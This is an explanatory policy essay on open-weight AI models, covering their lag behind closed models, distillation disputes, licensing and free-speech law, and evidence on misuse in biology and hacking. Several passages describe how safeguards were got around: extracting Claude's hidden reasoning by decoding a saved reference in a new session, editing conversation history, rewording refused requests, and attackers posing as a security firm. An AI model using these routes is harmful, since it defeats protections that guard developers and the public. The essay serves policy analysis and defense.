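Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights China's Moonshot published on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

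Raschka's method excludes unreleased models, so the gap to the best model in existence may be larger. A single release can also be unusually good. Epoch AI averages over a longer period and finds that the best open models have trailed by four months on its own index since January 2026.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

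Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can finish, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given moment they can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The figure for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. One such forecast has already failed. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index in June, which put the gap at zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

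None of these figures measures danger. A model could trail by four months overall and still be level with the frontier in hacking.

### Who uses open models, and why

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024, and by mid-2026 they had about 61% of usage among its top models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The two percentages may cover different sets of models, but that difference could not explain such a large rise.

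OpenRouter's figures don't show that most people use Chinese AI. The service makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, and its figures leave out ChatGPT and everyone who buys directly from a developer. They also leave out people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, the users a regulator worried about misuse would most like to count.

Open models are popular partly because of their price. In September, Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 on one index and cost 30% as much. This competition also helps customers who use only closed models, because closed developers have to respond to it.

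Other users want a model they can keep. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Governments have a similar motive, which the shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's open Qwen models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch these models off, but their owners still depend on Alibaba to publish the next version of Qwen.

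Researchers can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, but without a full account of its training data they can't repeat the training to find out why it behaves as it does. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) counts OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, as fully open source, but none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with such an account.

### What publication adds

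Supporters of open release answer the safety objection by asking about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. If a library book explains how to pick a lock as well as a chatbot does, publishing the chatbot changes very little.

Amazon's Ergo supports this argument. Its weights came out on 1 December, four weeks after those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher overall. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, attackers gained little from its release. Withholding it would have deprived honest users of an American alternative.

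The argument is weaker for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.1 was already as capable, but it had safeguards against hacking requests, and the company running it could close accounts. An attacker would compare Kimi with the best model they could already run without such limits, which was usually the previous leading open model. By that comparison, each new leading open model adds to what attackers can do.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. Suppose each new open model lets criminals carry out 5% more successful attacks than the one before. Each increase looks tolerable on its own, but after ten releases the number of successful attacks has risen by 63%. A government that uses marginal risk therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous one.

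### How distillation works

Open models have partly kept up by learning from closed ones. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves its answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, on those answers until the student tends to answer the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when a competitor secretly distills its models through fake accounts.

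The most valuable answers include the teacher model's reasoning, because the student model can then learn the steps as well as the conclusion. This is why Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning. Its system returns a coded reference that Claude can use to look up that reasoning later in the conversation.

In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) said that Moonshot got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full text. Moonshot had also been forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, which Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent Claude surveillance data this way.

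Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 151 million to Alibaba. Both numbers are small compared with the amount of text used to train a model. If each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges contain 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. So a company that distils still has to train a strong model of its own first. But the later training that shapes how a model reasons and codes needs far less text, and Anthropic's experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

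A student model doesn't inherit its teacher model's safeguards. If the student's developer publishes its weights, people whom the teacher's host would have refused can run the student themselves and get some of the same abilities.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Anthropic first accused Moonshot in February 2026, when it also accused two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. CyberScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), repeated the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies.

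The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is detailed, but there is less evidence about Fable in particular. Anthropic found that Moonshot had sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus, an older family of Claude models. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had fewer than 20 days to use Fable 5 before releasing K3. That would be enough time to collect data for a last round of training, but hardly enough to build K3 around Fable.

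The agencies were also careless about dates. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, though both came out later that year. This is a reason not to rely on the agencies' list alone, though it doesn't refute the charge against Moonshot.

China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry is right that the method is common, but that is not a response to the complaint about fake accounts.

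Washington had threatened investigations and sanctions. One option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that no Chinese developer had been added to the list over distillation by mid-October. The November rule on rented chips restricts Moonshot, but it applies to every company headquartered in China, whether or not the company has copied anything.

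So far the American companies have done most of the enforcement themselves. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic stopped letting users edit a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract reasoning. It also began charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful.

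There are signs that safeguards against distillation work. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because these safeguards had improved, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. But when Fable's safeguards thwarted Z.ai's earlier attempt to copy hacking skills, it switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, because their safeguards were weaker. One company's safeguards therefore protect its own model much better than they prevent the same ability from being copied from other models. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which the public can't use.

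The security agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. That could make the copied data less useful, but customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. AI researchers objected when this happened to them with Fable 5 in June.

### Policies for open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act on it. Evidence from a released model can inform decisions about later models, but it can't undo the release.

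The Trump administration also supports open release. It defended open-weight models in the same week of July 2026 that it accused Moonshot, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

Congress is considering narrower limits on what the government may use. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models and software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department and extend it to "derivative models", which include those substantially made from a listed model by fine-tuning or distillation. Neither bill would affect a criminal who downloaded Qwen, but an American start-up that adapted it could lose its government customers under either one, however harmless its product.

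In a staged release, the developer holds back the weights while it learns how people use the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, which is less than half the time that Executive Order 14409 allows officials to examine a model. A delay helps only if somebody studies the model in that time and the developer is willing to cancel the release.

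A capability limit would forbid publication of any model that exceeds a set level of skill in a field such as hacking or virology. This targets the danger more directly than a limit on model size or training computation. But users can train an open-weight model further, so testers have to consider what it could do after that training as well as what it does when tested. They learn almost nothing about such a model if they only ask it for help with an attack and it refuses.

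### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability. Teaching a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, but removing dangerous material from the training data should leave less for a user to recover.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point gain. It also doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which might frustrate a beginner but would make little difference to an attacker who can try many targets.

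This is probably because hacking draws mostly on general coding skill. A model that can find a bug to fix it can also find that bug to exploit it, and no developer would remove programming from its training data. Anthropic's distillation experiments also support this explanation, since student models gained dangerous abilities even from exchanges that contained little about hacking or biology.

The method may work better where an ability depends on particular facts that a model couldn't easily deduce, such as an unusual laboratory procedure. Even then, someone who has the weights and the missing documents can train the model on those documents or paste them into a request. Removal did little harm to the performance of Moonshot's model, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open-weight models in December. It is therefore a sensible precaution for any developer that intends to publish a model,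 but weak evidence that the model is safe to publish.

### Whether weights are speech

A law that required permission to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge in American courts under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which could include posting it on the internet.

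Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, sued for the right to publish it. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code, the version programmers write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed and struck down the licensing rules that restricted its publication. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, but left the government room to regulate what the code does.

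Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. The appeals court in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, is speech, but Mark and Scher read the court as having denied that it is.

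Weights look more like object code than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer meant. A developer could reply that the law protects digital recordings of songs, which are also lists of numbers that only a machine can play. But a musician chooses what a song expresses, whereas a developer learns much of what its model will say by testing it. The government would probably have a stronger case than it had against Bernstein, though no court has decided the question.

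If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official allows it. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the fact, because an official can suppress something by not answering, and the public never learns what it missed. Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on particular information, such as secret AI research, from an administrative permit system. The government could defend such a ban only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a permit system if Congress authorises it and the procedure is fair.

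In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that legislators should build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. The censor must also go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.

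Under a system like this, a developer might submit its weights and be free to publish them after 30 days unless the government had asked a judge to stop it. The law would have to define the forbidden abilities clearly enough for developers to test for them, and a classified benchmark would make that difficult. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would almost certainly fail, because it gave no details of the danger and set no deadline for the government.

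A licence for American developers wouldn't cover the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen, and barring Americans from downloading them would raise its own free-speech problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

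## Whether restricting access keeps models from bad actors

Licences, export controls and identity checks all cost honest users something, so they are worth having only if they prevent enough harm. The argument for them needs five premises:

1. The model gives harmful users a real ability that they lacked.
2. They cannot get the same ability elsewhere.
3. Whoever controls access can tell harmful users from harmless ones.
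4. The harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.
5. Whoever controls access will not abuse that power.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a framework for testing most of these. They think restricting an ability in advance is blunt but justified when the possible harm is large, later measures such as punishing the culprit are too weak, and the restriction can leave most legitimate use alone. They give nuclear weapons as an example of something that is hard to defend against once someone has it.

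They express the trade-off as a product of four ratios:

(number of misuses / number of uses) × (harm per misuse / value per use) × (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (effect on misuses caught / effect on uses caught)

If the result is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these terms, but the formula lists what a government would need to find out.

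### Help with biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without instructions for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used a chatbot. The chatbots ran the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

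Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot. But the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

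That interval includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so it is weak evidence that chatbots don't help.

The chatbots' own mistakes also explain part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Sixty chatbot users requested materials, but only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others failed with a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026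 no longer make several of these mistakes. No comparable laboratory trial of the latest models seems to exist yet.

Chatbots help much more with biology done on a computer than with physical work. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), finds the same contrast between digital and physical work.

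*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the help of an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. By the standard Amazon had set in advance, the model gave material help only with radiological attacks, and Amazon retrained it until it no longer did. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts had to guess which would work.

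The evidence on biology is therefore mixed, and the most reassuring evidence is the oldest. It would be risky to assume that inexperience will keep stopping people. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

### Help with hacking

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test, an attack on a simulated company network with good security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

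AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. A faulty router setting also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The test measured what a model can do alone, not how much it would help a criminal, but a criminal who could get the same result just by stating a goal would need very little skill.

Outside evaluators and OpenAI give different accounts of how strong a defense GPT-6 Astra can defeat. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, and gives it the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The accounts may differ because the tests used different targets. The difference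 matters less for ordinary businesses, whose networks are often easier to attack than any of the targets tested.

Criminals and states have already used hosted models in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though the model sometimes made up passwords. By contrast, when OpenAI closed accounts linked to five state-backed groups in February 2024, it judged that its models gave hackers only limited extra help.

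These records come from the companies themselves and cover only the misuse they noticed. They rarely show whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. Companies have no such records for models that people download and run themselves. There is also hardly any record of AI-enabled terrorism. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major attack as still to come and makes nine predictions about how it might happen.

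### Whether harmful users can go elsewhere

Restricting access to one model does little if an attacker can get equal help from another. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Distillation may narrow it further.

Some developers now test whether a new model would help bad actors more than models that are already available. Before releasing Beam, Reflection compared it with Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, on how much each helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, covered one virus and produced no statistically significant result.

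People may also be able to rebuild what a developer withholds. Some developers of specialised biology models publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such a model from this limited information. If they can, keeping the original model private does much less to prevent misuse.

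In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier concludes that controlling one model achieves little while all of them are improving. He wrote this a week after the June order against Fable 5. He emphasises the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and coordinates its work. A company in Prague wrote a better harness for a smaller, cheaper model and matched the few hacking results of Anthropic's Mythos that outsiders could check. Building a harness doesn't require a data centre, so limits on chips or on a single company's model don't prevent this.

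Since he expects rivals to catch up within a year, Schneier thinks a ban can only delay the problem.

### What a delay is worth

Schneier accepts that a delay could help if people used the time well, but he thinks this would take international cooperation that no institution can organise. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that dangerous abilities will spread, but is more hopeful about the time before they do. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know which abilities attackers will soon have. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws without waiting for a treaty.

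How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. A four-month delay would leave 25% of the flaws for attackers, and a seven-month delay would leave 9%. If repairing half took eight months, as it might in a hospital with old equipment, 71% would remain after four months and 55% after seven. The delay is therefore most useful to organisations that already maintain their software well.

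Defenders also need the model during the delay. The June order failed here because it took Mythos 5 away from companies that were using it to find flaws. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours giving defenders access first and warns that blanket or permanent limits could concentrate power and make society less resilient.

A delay of a few months helps less in biology. Companies that make DNA can update their screening quickly, but new vaccines and better ventilation in public buildings usually take much longer. To benefit from the delay, a government would have to start that work before a dangerous model existed.

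### Telling harmful users from harmless ones

Screening every user runs into the same problem as filtering every email request for phishing. Take another invented example, in which a service has one million users and 100 of them are malicious. Its screen stops 90% of the malicious users and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest:

Malicious users stopped: 100 × 0.90 = 90

Legitimate users refused: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

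The screen lets ten malicious users through. It refuses 10,089 people, about 111 honest users for each malicious one.

The company could instead screen only people who ask for a few dangerous abilities, such as writing exploits or modifying viruses. Suppose that 2,000 legitimate users and 80 of the malicious ones want these abilities, and that the screen is just as accurate:

| | Screening everyone | Screening a few abilities |
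|---|---|---|
| **Malicious users stopped** | 90 | 72 |
| **Malicious users not stopped** | 10 | 28 |
| **Legitimate users refused** | 9,999 | 20 |
| **Malicious share of those refused** | 0.9% | 78% |

The narrower screen spares nearly 10,000 honest people and lets 18 more malicious users through. Most of the malicious users who get past it never wanted a restricted ability. They might be writing fraudulent emails, so this kind of screen suits hacking and virology much better than fraud.

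The assumption of equal accuracy is generous to the narrow screen, because a burglar and a professional tester may ask for the same exploit. If the narrow screen wrongly refused 10% of legitimate users, it would turn away 200 of them, and the malicious share of refused users would fall to 26%, which is still far better than 0.9%.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, about half of attackers would get through within seven attempts. This matches rewording a request until the model answers more closely than it matches identity checks, because a company that has rejected someone's passport can recognise it the next time.

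Companies publish only some of the figures needed for a real calculation. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't report how often Astra refused innocent requests, though it expected the safeguards to cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wants. No one outside the companies knows how many of their users are malicious, either. If only ten in the million were, the broad screen would refuse more than 1,000 honest people for each malicious user it stopped.

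Other evidence suggests that the safeguards of the time were easy to get past. In Zhang's experiment, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. The Chinese group that misused Claude told it they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing a client's defences. An identity check might have exposed that lie, unless the group had used a front company.

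Anderljung and Hazell, like Narayanan and Kapoor, suggest judging users by a pattern of behaviour instead of one request. OpenAI now does something similar by making Astra refuse more kinds of request from accounts the company rates as higher risk. This spares most honest users the extra refusals, but Astra may answer several harmful requests before the company notices the pattern.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

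Whether stopping one malicious user justifies 111 wrongful refusals depends on how much harm the refusals do and how much damage that user would have done. If a refusal costs an honest user $100, the broad screen breaks even when the average malicious user it stops would have done about $11,100 of damage. The criminal who demanded ransoms of more than $500,000 would probably have done more than that, but the average sender of phishing emails might not have.

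If 80% of the malicious users who are turned away do the same damage with another model, the break-even figure rises fivefold, to about $55,500. The narrow screen has a much lower break-even figure. Even if each of the 20 professionals it wrongly refused lost $10,000, it would break even at about $2,800 of damage per malicious user turned away, or $13,900 if 80% of them switched to another model.

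A rough average like this is not much use for judging the risk of a catastrophe. For an attack that would kill a million people, a restriction that lowers the yearly chance by 1 in 1,000 saves 1,000 lives a year on average, while one that lowers it by 1 in 10 million saves one life every ten years. No evidence shows which of these is closer to the truth, and a restriction that works leaves little to measure, because companies can count the accounts they close but not the attacks they prevent.

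Some restrictions are easier to judge than others. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting an app for making fake nude pictures of real people would lose almost nothing, because the app has so little legitimate value. Restricting models that can write spear phishing messages, which are tailored to a particular victim, would block much more legitimate use, because the text looks so much like honest email.

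Drug-discovery software falls between the two. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in such a program so that it looked for poisons, and within hours it listed more than 40,000 molecules. Anderljung and Hazell propose offering these programs only through a hosted service that filters out very toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who need those results. The two researchers had built their program from public data and software, so a determined person could still do the same. Anderljung and Hazell still think a filter is worthwhile because it leaves fewer people able to do harm, but they expect checks by companies that make chemicals to order to matter more.

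### Who controls the gatekeeper

A government that can cut off a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed it. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that American officials face few clear limits when they penalise AI companies, and that this endangers constitutionally protected speech.

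The order against Fable 5 shows why the worry is reasonable, whatever the officials' motives were. Anthropic showed the White House's report on the alleged bypass to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. She said, in an *Atlantic* account quoted by Willison (2026), that Fable had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix the code. She considered this normal defensive work. Officials evidently saw something more dangerous, and the public had no way to judge who was right.

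One answer is to publish the criteria for such an order. If the government had said in advance which abilities would justify withdrawing a model, outsiders could have asked whether Fable 5 had them and whether rival models did too. Anderljung and Hazell note that secrecy has some value, because drivers who know where the speed cameras are will slow down only there. But the government could name the forbidden abilities and still keep its test questions secret.

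An appeal would make officials show their evidence to someone who doesn't work for them. A judge could examine classified material in private, as American courts do in some surveillance cases. This review would work badly if the judge heard only the government's experts, so the company would need lawyers and engineers with security clearances. The appeal would also have to be quick, since a company can lose many of its customers in a month.

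A time limit would protect a company even if it never went to court. With a limit of 14 days, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had justified an extension. Officials might renew orders out of habit, so a sensible law would require stronger evidence for each renewal. The law could also let the government act immediately in an emergency, because the company would not wait long for a review.

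None of these safeguards has had a real test in this field. The June order is the only such order against a model already in public use, and the government lifted it before any court ruled on it. One case can't show how often officials would abuse the power, or whether a judge would stop them.

AI companies need similar limits, because they make far more of these decisions than governments do. A company could turn away a critic or a competitor and call it a security measure. Customers who are wrongly refused by one company can now often use another company's model, which gives them some protection against such abuse, but malicious users can do the same. If governments and companies closed off those alternatives, access limits would stop more attackers, but wrongly refused customers would need a fair appeal much more.
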